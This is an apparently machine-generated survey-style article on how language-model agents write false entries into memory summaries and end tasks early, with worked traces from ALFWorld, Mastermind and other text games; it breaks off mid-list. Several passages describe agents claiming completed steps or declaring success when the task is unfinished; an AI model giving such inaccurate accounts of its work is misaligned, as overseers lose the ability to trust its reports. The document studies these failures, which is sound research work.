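# False entries in AI agents' memory summaries and early stopping

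## How an agent writes its memory and decides that it is finished

A language-model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment such as a text game, a code repository or a set of business apps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. On long tasks, the history of actions and results becomes too long for the model to read at once, or to read well. Many agents therefore work from a memory summary, which is model-written text that replaces part or all of the history. Sometimes the summary records an event that never happened. An agent that acts on such an entry may skip a step it still needs to do, or end the task before the work is complete, which researchers call premature termination. If the agent also reports success, the result is a false success. InfoQ (2026), a trade publication for software developers, lists loss of context and premature termination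 as common problems in autonomous coding. The two can occur separately, and whether a false entry leads to an early stop depends on how the agent writes its summary and on who or what ends the run.

### The loop and the update rule

An agent works in a loop. It takes an action, which may or may not change the environment, and the environment returns an observation, such as the text of a web page, an error message, or a line of description in a game. The observation shows only part of the environment's true state. In the simplest design, the software around the model adds every action and observation to a history, and the model reads all of it before each new action.

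This design works less well on long tasks. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a test in which a model must answer questions from facts scattered through a long text. Qwen2.5-14B-1M, a model built for very long inputs, scored 60% when the text was 7,000 tokens (word fragments) long and zero at 896,000. MemAgent, an agent on a model of the same size, read the text in pieces and rewrote a summary of at most about a thousand tokens after each piece. It scored 80% at the shorter length and 76% at the longer one. Its developers had trained it to work this way, so the summary alone does not explain its higher scores.

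Summaries also save space in interactive tasks. In *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025), three models played guessing games and handled customer-service problems while working from running notes. By the twentieth step, the notes averaged 21% of the length of the full history for DeepSeek V3, 27% for DeepSeek R1 and 52% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Their method calls the model twice per step. The first call is the state update, which rewrites the summary, and the second chooses an action. In words, the new summary is what the model produces from the task, the old summary, the last action and the last observation, together with a prompt that asks for the update. In symbols, with $g$ for the task, $m$ for the summary, $a$ for the action, $o$ for the observation it produced and $\pi$ for the model:

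$$m_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid g,\; m_{t-1},\; a_{t-1},\; o_{t-1},\; p_{\text{update}})$$

$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid g,\; m_t,\; p_{\text{act}})$$

The two $p$ terms are the prompts, and $\sim$ means that the model samples its output, so the same inputs can yield different summaries. Neither line includes the history, so everything before the last action reaches the model only through $m_{t-1}$. If the update after step 3 misreports that step, the model reads the error at step 5 with no older record to check it against, and only a new observation can contradict it.

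The wording of the prompts may make this worse. MemAgent's prompt instructs the model to "retain all relevant details from the previous memory", and the prompt in *ABBEL* instructs it to add all important new information. Neither prompt includes an instruction to check what the summary already contains. Many deployed products summarize only when the history has grown too long (developers call this compaction), but the same limit then applies to whatever the summary replaced.

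### What a summary cannot contain

A summary cannot hold more information about the true state than the history behind it. Liu and colleagues derive this from a chain: the true state $s_t$ shapes the history $h_t$, and the model writes the summary $m_t$ from the history. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

$$I(s_t; m_t) \le I(s_t; h_t)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The model that writes the summary has no view of the environment except through the history, so rewriting can lose information about the state and cannot add any. A summary may still contain a lucky guess. The guess then comes from the model's general knowledge of how such tasks go, and the model would have made it whatever the state was.

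The same derivation shows what an agent loses when it reads only the summary (the formula omits the time index $t$, and $\Pr$ stands for probability):

$$\Pr(s \mid m) = \sum_{h} \Pr(h \mid m)\,\Pr(s \mid h)$$

An agent's best estimate of the state from a summary is an average over all the histories that could have produced that summary. If an action succeeds in one history and fails in another, but both leave the same sentence in the summary, the agent cannot tell from the summary alone which history it is in.

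In principle, an agent can compress its history into a full probability distribution over the possible states, discard the history, and still make optimal decisions. Lidayan and colleagues cite this classical result from 1965. Written summaries, however, mostly contain statements with no indication of how uncertain they are. A few recent designs try to keep the uncertainty. The one in *LAMB* (2026) stores confirmed facts separately from the candidate locations of things the agent hasn't found yet.

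Clarity is easier to measure than accuracy. Liu and colleagues ask the model, from the summary alone, what progress it has made and what information it still needs, and they score the summary by how uncertain the answer is. In their tests, this uncertainty fell during successful runs and stayed flat or rose in failed ones. But a confidently worded false entry would presumably also produce a confident answer. One of their training comparisons also suggests that rewarding certainty doesn't ensure accuracy. When they rewarded certainty about the final answer, accuracy on texts of 56,000 tokens was 78.2%, compared with 80.5% when they rewarded results alone. They suspect that the certainty reward taught the model to be sure too soon.

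### Four faults in a summary

In an invented example, an agent must take a key from a table, use it to open a locked door and fetch a box from the room behind the door. Its summary can go wrong in four ways.

| Fault | What the history contains | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A sign places the box behind the door | Nothing about the box |
| Wrong inference | The key does not turn at the first try | "This key does not fit the door" |
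| Stale entry | The agent took the key and later put it down | "The agent holds the key" |
| Invented event | The attempt to take the key failed | "The agent took the key and holds it" |

*MemTrace* (2026), which traces errors in memory systems, distinguishes information that never entered the memory from information that a later update removed or degraded. A better first draft of the memory would prevent only the first kind of omission. As an example of wrong inference, Lidayan and colleagues describe a model that assumed, without grounds, that a secret code could not contain repeated characters.

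A stale entry was once true but no longer is. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a test of memory systems for chat assistants, gives the example of a user whose health had improved to "Good" and who then reports that it has worsened to "Poor", while the stored entry stays at "Good". Its list of memory faults (fabrication, errors, conflicts and omissions) is similar to the division in the table.

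A stale entry and an invented event can both put the words "holds the key" in the agent's memory, and only the history shows which it is. An invented event may also begin as a bad inference, when the model reads an attempt as a success. Any entry that records something that never happened counts here as an invented event, however the model arrived at it.

### Faithfulness and truth

The idea that a summary must be faithful to its source predates agents. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), a study of systems that summarize documents, defines a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document. An agent's input is its history, so its summary is faithful to the degree that it contains only what the history supports, even if it leaves things out.

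Faithfulness is also different from truth about the world. Suppose the agent opens the door and records in its summary that the door is open, and someone shuts it while the agent is elsewhere. The entry is now false, but it is still faithful to everything the agent has observed. An entry can also be true but unfaithful, as when the summary places the box in the back room before the agent has looked there or read anything about it, and the box happens to be there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls such content factual hallucination and remarks that it can even improve an ordinary summary. Guessing is a risky habit for an agent, since the next guess may be wrong and will look no different in the summary.

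An investigator can check whether a memory entry is faithful by reading the log of the run. To check whether the entry is true, the investigator must also inspect the environment, which is easy in a simulator and often hard in a live business system. An invented event is both unfaithful and false, so an investigator can usually detect it from a complete log.

### Where the published taxonomies put these faults

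In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) sort hallucinations by the stage of the loop at which they occur. They define memory-update hallucination as incorrect modification or deletion of memory content. In their example, a user cancels tomorrow morning's meetings and the agent clears the whole day. An invented event is an addition, so it fits this definition only loosely. It fits better under their broader heading of memorization hallucination, which includes reliance on fabricated memories. Another category, execution hallucination, covers agents that claim to have completed steps they never carried out, although both of its subtypes concern the choice and use of software tools.

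*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classifies actions instead of memory entries. An action can be unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or what the agent currently observes. In one case, an agent has to send two colleagues their passwords. It tries to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's, but the switch fails and the screen still shows Mike's chat. The agent proceeds as if it had switched and sends Mark's password to Mike.

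To measure this behaviour, the researchers froze runs at the critical moment and asked various models for the next action. When an earlier action had not had its expected effect, the models hallucinated the next action in between 20.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 56.4% (two Llama models) of cases. These figures are rough because another language model graded the actions, and it agreed with human graders only about three times in four. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025. They had the evidence of failure in front of them, so an agent can treat a failed action as done even without a faulty summary. An agent that works from summaries can write the same mistake into the summary that replaces the evidence.

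A classification of actions can miss a false memory entry. If the summary wrongly records that the agent has the key, walking to the door is consistent with what the model read. The error occurred one call earlier, in the state update, so a grader who sees only the summary and the action will find nothing wrong.

Other classification schemes label memory errors and early stopping separately. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, has one label for claimed actions that are absent from the log, another for false claims that the task is complete, and a third for forgotten state. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classifies premature termination as a control-flow failure and wrong context as a reasoning failure. One run can receive several of these labels, but they don't show whether one fault caused another.

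### From a false entry to an early stop

In the key example, the agent tries to pick up the key from too far away. The environment, a household text game called ALFWorld, returns "Nothing happens", as it does when an action has no effect. The state update still records that the agent holds the key.

Suppose that only the environment can end the run, either when the box is out of the room or after fifty steps. The agent walks to the door, but the door stays locked. If the next update corrects the entry, the agent has lost a few steps. Otherwise, it may keep trying the door until the steps run out, in which case the run fails but does not end early.

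An agent with a stop action can end the task itself. When it finds the door locked, it may report that the task is impossible and stop. Or later memory updates may falsely add that the door is open and the box has been fetched, and the agent then stops and reports success. If the whole task had been to take the key, the first false entry would have been enough for the agent to stop and report success. The risk of stopping early is therefore greatest when an invented event concerns the last open subgoal, the last intermediate condition that must still be met before the task is complete.

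An early stop by this route needs four conditions:

- A state update writes a false entry.
- The entry lasts until the agent decides whether to stop.
- The agent relies on the entry without checking it, for instance without looking at what it is carrying.
- The agent controls the ending.

If any one of them is missing, a false entry cannot cause an early stop in this way. Agents also stop early for reasons unrelated to memory, such as misreading an instruction, so an early stop does not prove that the memory contains a false entry.

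*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) gives direct evidence that false memory entries last and that agents rely on them. The paper studies agents that write a reflection after each failed attempt at a task and read it before the next attempt. In logs from ALFWorld with GPT-3.5, 50 tasks needed at least one reflection. In 16 of these, at least half of the later reflections nearly copied earlier ones, and none of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the object the task was about. One task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 reflections on it were about a tomato and a microwave, although the environment restated the correct task at every reset.

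Dixit and colleagues then erased the memory before each attempt. The agent completed two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, though they had taken seven and eight attempts with memory. It still did not complete the other 14 within ten attempts. The test therefore shows that false notes held the agent back in two cases, but their role in the other 14 is unclear. The measure is also crude, because it counts a reflection as false whenever the object's name is missing.

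The study's most effective remedy was to have a small program, instead of the model, diagnose failures. The program copied repeated actions and actions that had returned "Nothing happens" from the log into the reflection prompt. The share of reflections that named the right object rose to 86%, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. The agent wrote these reflections between attempts, and the study does not test whether a false entry makes an agent end a run early.

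Tests differ in what ends a run. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) separates runs in which the agent submitted a wrong final answer from runs in which it carried out several operations but hit the task limit without submitting anything. Only runs with a submitted answer can contain an early stop. Benchmarks also score stop actions differently, which affects how often early stopping appears in their results.

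### Written notes as a remedy

Researchers at first proposed written notes as a way to correct false ideas about a task. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), teams of three agents had to search five connected rooms for five bombs and defuse them. Each bomb required wire cutters of certain colours in a certain order. Each agent had cutters in two of the three colours and saw only the contents of the room it was in. The best teams used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Apart from the rules of the game, each agent kept only the last two rounds of history.

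Some of these agents' actions broke the rules, such as moving to a room with no connecting hallway, and others were legal but useless, such as searching for a bomb that the team had already defused. Li and colleagues traced the useless actions to false beliefs about the state of the game, which they blamed mainly on the lack of any explicit record. So they had the model update a short text about rooms, bombs and colour sequences after each observation, and kept that text in its context.

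Over three trials per condition, the share of valid actions rose from 71.8% without the notes to 86.1% with them, which means 50.7% fewer invalid ones. The team needed 12.3 rounds on average instead of 28.3, and it defused every bomb with or without the notes. The drop in invalid actions is weaker evidence of fewer false beliefs than it seems, because those beliefs appeared in actions that the rules allowed. More direct evidence comes from questions the experimenters asked the agents about their own knowledge during the game. Human annotators marked 97.2% of the answers correct with notes and 80.0% without. The study provides no evidence about early stopping, because a trial ended when the team had defused all the bombs, when 30 rounds had passed or when the agents were stuck repeating themselves.

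In that experiment the notes supplemented the recent history. In later designs they can replace it, so their quality matters much more. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) confirms that accurate beliefs improve an agent's decisions, but the researchers built those beliefs by hand for each benchmark. Lidayan and colleagues studied notes that the models wrote themselves and found omissions and errors that passed from each summary to the next. The errors came mainly from faulty reasoning about new observations and false memories of past interactions. Where agents did much worse with notes alone than with the full history, they generally did better with both. The models corrected themselves when an observation contradicted an entry, but sometimes they had already wasted turns by then.

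## Objects recorded as picked up in household text games

ALFWorld, the household game in the key example, suits the study of falsely recorded pickups because its replies are short and its simulator tracks exactly what the agent is carrying. A limited search of recent preprints found no study of an agent that both recorded an invented pickup in its memory summary and decided to stop early. The closest published traces contain a false pickup predicted by a model, a false placement reported by a simulator, and a real failure explained wrongly in an agent's memory. Whether the game's next reply can correct the false content depends on where that content appears.

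### What the game returns when a command fails

ALFWorld gives the agent a household task in text, such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine. The agent sees a list of furniture and appliances, has to search them for the object, and may have to clean, heat or cool it before putting it where the task requires. It types commands in a fixed form, for example "go to fridge 1", "open fridge 1" and "take egg 2 from fridge 1". It can hold only one object at a time.

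The game answers a successful command with a sentence about the change, such as "You pick up the handtowel 1 from the handtowelholder 1," and a failed one with only "Nothing happens." The agent gets this second reply when its hand is full, when the object is out of reach, and when the game does not recognise the wording of the command. It can also get this reply when it tries to go somewhere it already is. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a script that was at a drawer and tried to go to a desk at the same spot. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the script never checked the desk, which held the CDs it needed.

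The command "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1" names the object and the intended change, whereas the reply is two vague words that name neither an object nor a cause. If a model updating a summary gives the command more weight than the reply, it will record the attempt as a success. Conventions also differ between environments. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a file in a Unix terminal may print nothing informative even when the deletion worked.

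*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* prompts the agent to treat "Nothing happened" (a slight misquotation) as the sign of an invalid action and to try something else, but the agent still has to guess why the action was invalid.

### A predicted pickup

In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that can see a forecast before they act. The agent drafts a command, a language model predicts the game's reply, and the agent may then revise the command. To improve the forecasts, the system stores every real exchange with the game and gives the predicting model the five whose commands are worded most like the draft.

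In one task, the agent had to put two soap bottles in a cart, and the command being tested was to take soapbottle 2 from the garbage can. The retrieved exchanges showed that the agent had picked up soapbottle 1 from a shelf and had seen soapbottle 2 in the garbage can. The model predicted "You pick up the soapbottle 2 from the garbagecan 1," but the game replied "Nothing happens." Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the command failed, but the agent may still have been holding the first bottle.

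All the stored exchanges were true, so the false content was only in the prediction. A false prediction is easier to correct than a false summary entry because, once the agent executes the command, the system stores the real reply instead of the prediction.

This may be why forecasting errors had little effect on results. When the researchers kept clearing the memory, the share of ALFWorld replies that the model Gemma-4-26B-A4B predicted exactly fell from 52.9% to 43.9%. The share of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of five attempts fell by less than one percentage point. These results are only loosely comparable, because in the second test the memory lasted through all five attempts at a task. Poor forecasts can also reduce success. In one agent design, GPT-5.4-mini solved 49.3% of ALFWorld tasks without forecasts and 38.8% with forecasts from a rival method that predicts up to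 five steps ahead.

### A placement that only the simulator accepted

Researchers sometimes replace the game with a language model that reads each command and writes the reply. Long and colleagues tested how far success in such a simulation carries over to the real game, ALFWorld. They first had the agent work in the simulation, then replayed its commands unchanged in ALFWorld.

In one run, the agent had to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table. At step 17, it was holding box 2 and typed "put tissuebox 2 on coffeetable 1". This command fails in the real game because the version used in this study requires "move tissuebox 2 to coffeetable 1". But the simulator reported a successful placement, and from then on its state differed from the real game's.

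| Step | Command | Simulated result | Result in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | put tissuebox 2 on coffeetable 1 | Box 2 is on the table | "Nothing happens" |
| 19 | take tissuebox 3 from dresser 1 | The agent holds box 3 | "Nothing happens"; the agent still holds box 2 |
| 21 | put tissuebox 3 on coffeetable 1 | Box 3 is on the table and the task is complete | "Nothing happens"; the task is incomplete |

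The simulator's later replies were consistent with its first error, so the agent had no sign that anything was wrong. A summary entry that placed box 2 on the table would have matched the agent's observations but been false in the real game. The simulator that introduced the error also reported the success.

The researchers' improved simulator tracks the current state and uses rules and examples drawn from logs of the real game. It rejected the same command. The agent then checked its inventory, saw that it was still carrying box 2, found the "move" command in the help menu and finished the task. The same commands also worked in real ALFWorld.

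Over 100 tasks, the agent solved 93% when it played the real game. With the plain simulator it appeared to solve 97%, but only 3% of the tasks succeeded on replay. With the improved simulator it appeared to solve 88%, and 85% succeeded on replay. The 3% probably makes the plain simulator look worse than it is, because a replay cannot adapt. If the simulator always accepts "put", every task that needs a placement may fail on replay for that reason alone, whereas an agent playing the real game might have found the right wording.

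### A full hand and a wrong explanation

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which a false entry reached an agent's memory. When the agent is stuck, the paper's system can return the game to an earlier point while keeping a written memory of lessons from the abandoned attempt.

The agent, which ran on the model DeepSeek-V3, had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It took a hand towel instead, which filled its hand, and went to the sink. There it tried to clean the towel and then to take a bar of soap, and the game returned "Nothing happens" both times. At the countertop it found cloth 3, the kind of object it needed, and tried to take it while still holding the towel, but that failed too.

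The agent's full hand explains the refused pickups but not the failed cleaning, since agents in ALFWorld normally clean an object while holding it. Perhaps the game does not allow hand towels to be cleaned. The model that reviewed the attempt had only identical replies as evidence. It concluded that the soap was possibly not "interactable" and that the sink could not clean things, although logs from the same experiment contain 80 successful cleanings at a sink. As the refusals continued, the memory filled with versions of a rule that an item must be interactable before the agent can take it. Four of these versions listed cloth 3 as not interactable.

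The early rollbacks returned the agent to a point where it already held the towel. The fourth returned it to the start, empty-handed, and it took the towel again right away. Yu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the memory steered the agent back to the towel. But the agent had also gone straight for the towel in its first attempt, before the memory contained any lessons, which weakens that evidence. More plausibly, the memory discouraged the agent from trying the cloth when its hand was free.

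The entries about the cloth correctly recorded that the pickups had failed but inferred the wrong cause. They did not lead the agent to stop early. It could have ended the run with a final response, but it kept trying until it had used all 100 steps. The researchers picked this run as an example of repeated failed recovery and allowed it more steps than usual, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures occur. Across their ALFWorld tests, DeepSeek-V3 solved 94.0% of tasks with the rollback system and 85.8% with a standard agent design that has no recovery mechanism.

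More specific error messages can also mislead agents. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, another agent tried to pick up a battery that was in a different room. The game returned "No known action matches that input", and the agent's memory recorded the command's wording as the problem. The same command worked after a rollback returned the agent to the room with the battery.

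*From Language to Action* (2026) studied language models that control robots. The models tended to make a new plan after trying to pick something up while already holding an object, but they sometimes wrongly treated the error as resolved.

### Whether agents act on a reported failure

Chen and Chen used a set of tests called LOOKOUT to measure how often agents overlook a failed action, a rate that individual traces cannot show. They tested six open models: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and four versions that other researchers had trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning. Each model received the task, the last two exchanges, the current observation and a list of the commands the game would accept. None of the models kept a memory summary.

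In one test, the researchers took 381 moments just after an object had been taken, heated, cooled or cleaned successfully. They replaced the report of success with "Nothing happens", changed the list of commands to match, and measured how far the model's choice of action shifted:

$$R = \sigma\,[\pi(A \mid x') - \pi(A \mid x)]$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the edited one, and $\pi(A \mid x)$ is the probability that the model chooses action $A$. The edit makes $A$ either right or wrong, and $\sigma$ is $+1$ or $-1$ so that a shift in the right direction counts as positive. A model that follows the edit completely scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0.

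Five of the six models scored below 0.1. GiGPO-7B, which had the highest success rate in normal play, scored 0.03, so the false report of failure changed the probability by about three percentage points. The sixth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a different method, GRPO, scored 0.30.

A second test used whole games in which each valid manipulation had a 30% chance of actually failing and leaving the game unchanged. GiGPO-7B repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases, yet its success rate fell only from 91.8% to 87.3%. It usually detected the failure later, when the next command it needed was missing from the list, which added 7.4 steps per game. The success rate of a simple script that never checked its results fell from 100% to 33.6%. After a rule was added to repeat any action that returned "Nothing happens", the script solved every game again and needed fewer than two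 extra steps.

These agents mostly acted as if a failed action had worked, but the tests cannot show whether an agent with a memory summary would also have recorded the action as a success. The list of valid commands helped the agents recover, and an agent without one might notice the failure much later.

Another LOOKOUT test more closely resembles a false memory entry. The researchers added a false statement about the object's location to the task description. GiGPO-7B went to the named place first in all 134 games in previously unseen rooms, and its success rate fell by 26.9 percentage points. A false sentence in a summary could mislead an agent in a similar way, though the agent may trust a task description more than its own notes.

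The models in these tests are small, and the Qwen2.5 family dates from 2024. Their training may also have included no random failures, in which case they had little reason to learn to repeat a valid action. Chen and Chen propose training a comparison agent on games with random failures, to distinguish whether agents fail to read the game's reply or lack practice in responding to it.

### Keeping the inventory by fixed rules

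An ordinary program can keep the record of what the agent holds, so the language model never writes it. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* describes such a program for ALFWorld. The program parses each of the game's replies and updates the agent's location and inventory, the contents of the places it has searched, and whether each object is clean, heated or cooled. "You pick up the soapbottle 1 from the shelf 1" puts the bottle in the inventory. A correct rule leaves the inventory unchanged after "Nothing happens". The agent can retrieve this record at any time without using a step.

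The program treats only the locations of unseen objects as uncertain. If the game could have put the object in any of $n$ places in the room, each place $r$ starts with the same probability:

$$b_0(r) = \frac{1}{n}$$

When the agent searches a place and does not find the object, the program sets the probability that the object is there to zero and rescales the others. With seven possible cabinets, each starts at about 0.14, and after one failed search the remaining six rise to about 0.17. The program calculates these numbers, and the language model reads them together with the inventory and chooses an action.

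The full system adds a checker that examines each command before the game executes it. If the command would fail, the checker tells the agent why and suggests a fix, such as freeing its hand first. The agent with the towel did not have this information.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ALFWorld and two other text games. The full system improved on the plain agent in every comparison. For the two smaller models, they also tried the exact record without the probabilities, which helped in some settings, but the version with probabilities did consistently better. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from more efficient searching rather than a correct inventory. Sonnet already solved most ALFWorld tasks, so it mainly became slightly faster. They measured reward against the number of steps, so the results do not show how many false entries the program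 prevented.

The method works only where a program can parse the replies. ALFWorld describes each change in one of a few fixed sentences, but the researchers still had to write separate rules for each game. Long and colleagues had a model derive rules from logs instead. For ALFWorld, 17 of 23 candidate rules were reliable enough for a program to execute, compared with only 3 of 12 for a Unix terminal. Where replies are less regular, a model has to interpret them, and it can again mistake an attempt for a success.

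A model's own written record can still help in such settings. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that act from camera images. In one log, a model without a written memory moved on too soon from picking up a radio to placing it. With a memory, the model could record that a grasp had failed, reopen the gripper and try again.

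### Who ends the episode

In standard ALFWorld, the evaluator ends the episode when the task's conditions hold or the steps run out, so a false record of a pickup can waste steps but cannot by itself cause an early stop. The test software in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* also ends a run after ten invalid actions in a row. An agent that kept trying to place an object it did not hold could trigger that limit, which would end the run even though the agent had not decided that the task was complete.

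*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes the closest published case to an agent stopping after its memory falsely recorded a pickup. An ALFWorld agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp, which requires holding the vase while the lamp is on. It used ExpeL, a method that draws written rules from earlier runs. Under one rule, the task was complete once the lamp was on and the object was at the lamp's location, either in the agent's hand or on the surface. The agent turned on a lamp beside a vase on the desk and declared the task done. Without the memory, it completed the same task.

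This is direct evidence that a false memory can lead an agent to declare success too soon. However, the false memory was a rule about what counts as finished, not a record of a pickup that never happened. The rule also contradicted one of the runs it was based on. In that run, the lamp was on with a pencil beside it from the fourth turn, but the episode continued until the agent picked up the pencil on the eighth.

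## Invented feedback in a game of Mastermind

A game of Mastermind lets a reader follow an invented event from its origin into the agent's memory summary, which none of the household traces does. At the fifth step, DeepSeek R1 recalled feedback that the game had never given and used it to rule out the correct answer. The trace comes from *ABBEL*, Lidayan and colleagues' study of running notes. Because Mastermind has exact rules, a reader can work out what R1's summary should have contained and compare it with what R1 wrote.

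### Acting from notes alone

Lidayan and colleagues call the summary a belief state. In the prompt for rewriting it, they warn the model that it will not see the history when it acts, so the new text must contain everything the model needs. For comparison, they also tested the same models with the full history, and with the full history plus the models' own belief states.

The three models attempted 40 tasks in each of five environments, including Twenty Questions, Mastermind and customer service. When the models had only their beliefs instead of the full history, the success rate fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's drop is at most about seven tasks out of 40 and is the largest across the five environments, so some of it may be chance. None of these models is recent. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and Google gives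 17 June 2025 as the release date of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In several environments, the agents did about as well using beliefs as using the history. R1 also reasoned less because it no longer began each turn by reviewing the whole game. In Mastermind, as in some other games, R1 succeeded about as often with beliefs alone as with both beliefs and history. The trace therefore shows how an invented event can arise, but not that such events were common or usually made R1 lose.

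### The update, worked through

In many environments, nobody can say exactly what a correct summary would be. In one round of Twenty Questions, the answer was "waistcoat". After 15 questions, R1's notes listed as confirmed that the garment was a strapless bridal piece, and Gemini's notes on the same puzzle listed a collar and short sleeves. Readers cannot tell from the notes alone whether the models misrecorded the answers or received wrong ones.

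The study's test games, including this version of Mastermind, come from *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025). The player has 12 guesses to find a secret four-digit code, in which digits may repeat. After each guess, the game reports the number of exact matches (right digit, right position) and partial matches (right digit, wrong position).

The secret was 4518. According to R1's belief state, the code had no 0, 6 or 9 and began with 45, followed by one digit from 1, 2 and 3 and one from 7 and 8, in either order. That leaves 12 codes. R1 guessed 4517, and the game returned three exact matches and no partial ones. The table groups the 12 codes by the feedback 4517 would have received if each were the secret.

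| Feedback on the guess 4517 | Codes that would produce it |
|---|---|
| 4 exact | 4517 |
| 3 exact, 0 partial | 4518, 4527, 4537 |
| 2 exact, 2 partial | 4571 |
| 2 exact, 1 partial | 4572, 4573, 4581 |
| 2 exact, 0 partial | 4528, 4538, 4582, 4583 |

The new belief state should therefore have listed 4518, 4527 and 4537. R1 listed only 4527 and 4537, and it added 1 and 8 to the excluded digits, although both are in the secret.

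The cause is in R1's reasoning during the update, where it recalled that its third guess, 4578, had received a partial match. In their comment on the trace, Lidayan and colleagues write that R1 had never guessed 4568. The comment probably contains a slip, because it goes on to explain that R1 took the 7 to be the partial match, and 4568 has no 7. Their example omits the earlier guesses, so a reader cannot check the third one. The recalled feedback is false either way, because both 4578 and 4568 score three exact matches and no partial match against the secret 4518.

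Apart from the invented feedback, R1's deduction is sound. If 4578 really had scored two exact matches and one partial, six of the 12 codes would fit: 4517, 4527, 4537, 4581, 4582 and 4583. Of these, only 4527 and 4537 also fit the real feedback on 4517, and R1 kept those two.

R1 recorded in its belief state only the conclusions it drew from the invented feedback, not the feedback itself. At the next step, the model reads a list of two codes with no sign of how it arrived at them. An investigator who saw only the summaries would call this a wrong inference, and would need the reasoning trace to find the invented feedback. R1's previous belief state also contained conclusions without the guesses and replies that supported them, so R1 had no record that could contradict the false memory. A few lines listing each guess and its score would have been enough to expose the error.

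With the correct list of three, the agent needed at most two more guesses. The guess 4527 would score four exact matches if it were the secret, three if the secret were 4537, and two if it were 4518. R1's shorter list has no place for the third result. If the agent guesses 4527 and scores two, it learns that its notes are wrong somewhere, but the notes no longer record that 4517 scored three. It may then have to spend guesses recovering what it already knew. (In games with less pointed feedback, a false entry can outlast many contrary observations.)

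The error could not make the agent stop early, because the agent has no way to declare itself finished. A game ends only when the agent finds the code or runs out of guesses. The error instead wastes guesses and, at worst, makes the agent lose the game.

### Two causes, and what the history adds

The Mastermind error began with a false memory. The other main cause that Lidayan and colleagues found was faulty reasoning about new feedback, which occurred in a second game, Combination Lock. The secret consists of three different characters, and the game gives feedback on each character of a guess separately. Early in its training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, guessed 0, 1, 2. The feedback showed that 0 was in the lock but not in first position, and that 1 and 2 were not in the lock. The model repeated these facts correctly in its reasoning, but then wrote in its belief state that the first position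 could be 1 or 2.

The model could already see the feedback when it made this mistake, so access to the history would not have added any information at that point. It would have kept the feedback available at the next step, giving the model another chance to get it right. The history helps more directly with a false memory, because the model can check it for the guess in its memory.

R1 does check its belief state against the history when it has both, as it did in a game of Wordle, where the player has to find a five-letter word. According to the belief state, the word ended in ART. R1 went back to the feedback on an earlier guess, STARE, to check why T was in the fifth position, and worked out again that T could go nowhere else. Lidayan and colleagues regard this as wasted effort, and it was, since the entry was correct. But the same kind of check would probably have exposed the invented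 feedback in the Mastermind game.

### Newer models and a checking step

Newer models can perform better when they act on their beliefs instead of the raw history, if those beliefs are checked. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, tested Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 with a system that keeps a structured record of the world and of what the task still requires. Before the agent commits an update, a second call to the same model checks whether new or changed entries contradict each other, the latest observation or other evidence from the run. The agent then revises the update and acts on the result.

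This system beat the raw history for all three models on all four benchmarks, which covered household tasks in ALFWorld, long tasks in LOCA-Bench, diagnosis of software failures and medical diagnosis. The contribution of the check is clearest in LOCA-Bench, where the figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| Model | Raw history | Beliefs without the check | Beliefs with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
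| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6 | 44.6 | 56.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 70.9 |

Without the check, agents acting from beliefs did about as well as agents reading the history, and slightly worse for two of the three models. The check mattered less elsewhere. Removing it in ALFWorld lowered Qwen3.7-Plus's score by 14.9 percentage points but the two stronger models' scores by only about two each, and in medical diagnosis every model's score fell by less than one point. On those two benchmarks, agents acting from beliefs without the check still scored higher than agents reading the raw history. Part of that advantage may come from another component, left on in this comparison, that detects when an agent is stuck and redirects it.

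With Qwen3.7-Plus, the system used about 1.8 million tokens per case to diagnose a software failure, five times as many as with the raw history, and accuracy rose from 24.3% to 38.8%. These success rates are consistent with the view that unchecked updates are a weakness of acting from beliefs, but they do not measure how many of the faults were invented events.

### Belief grading

Lidayan and colleagues tried to improve the updates themselves through training. A success or failure at the end of a game says little about which update went wrong, so they added a separate reward for individual belief states, which they call belief grading. It works as follows:

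1. The agent plays a game and writes a belief state after every move.
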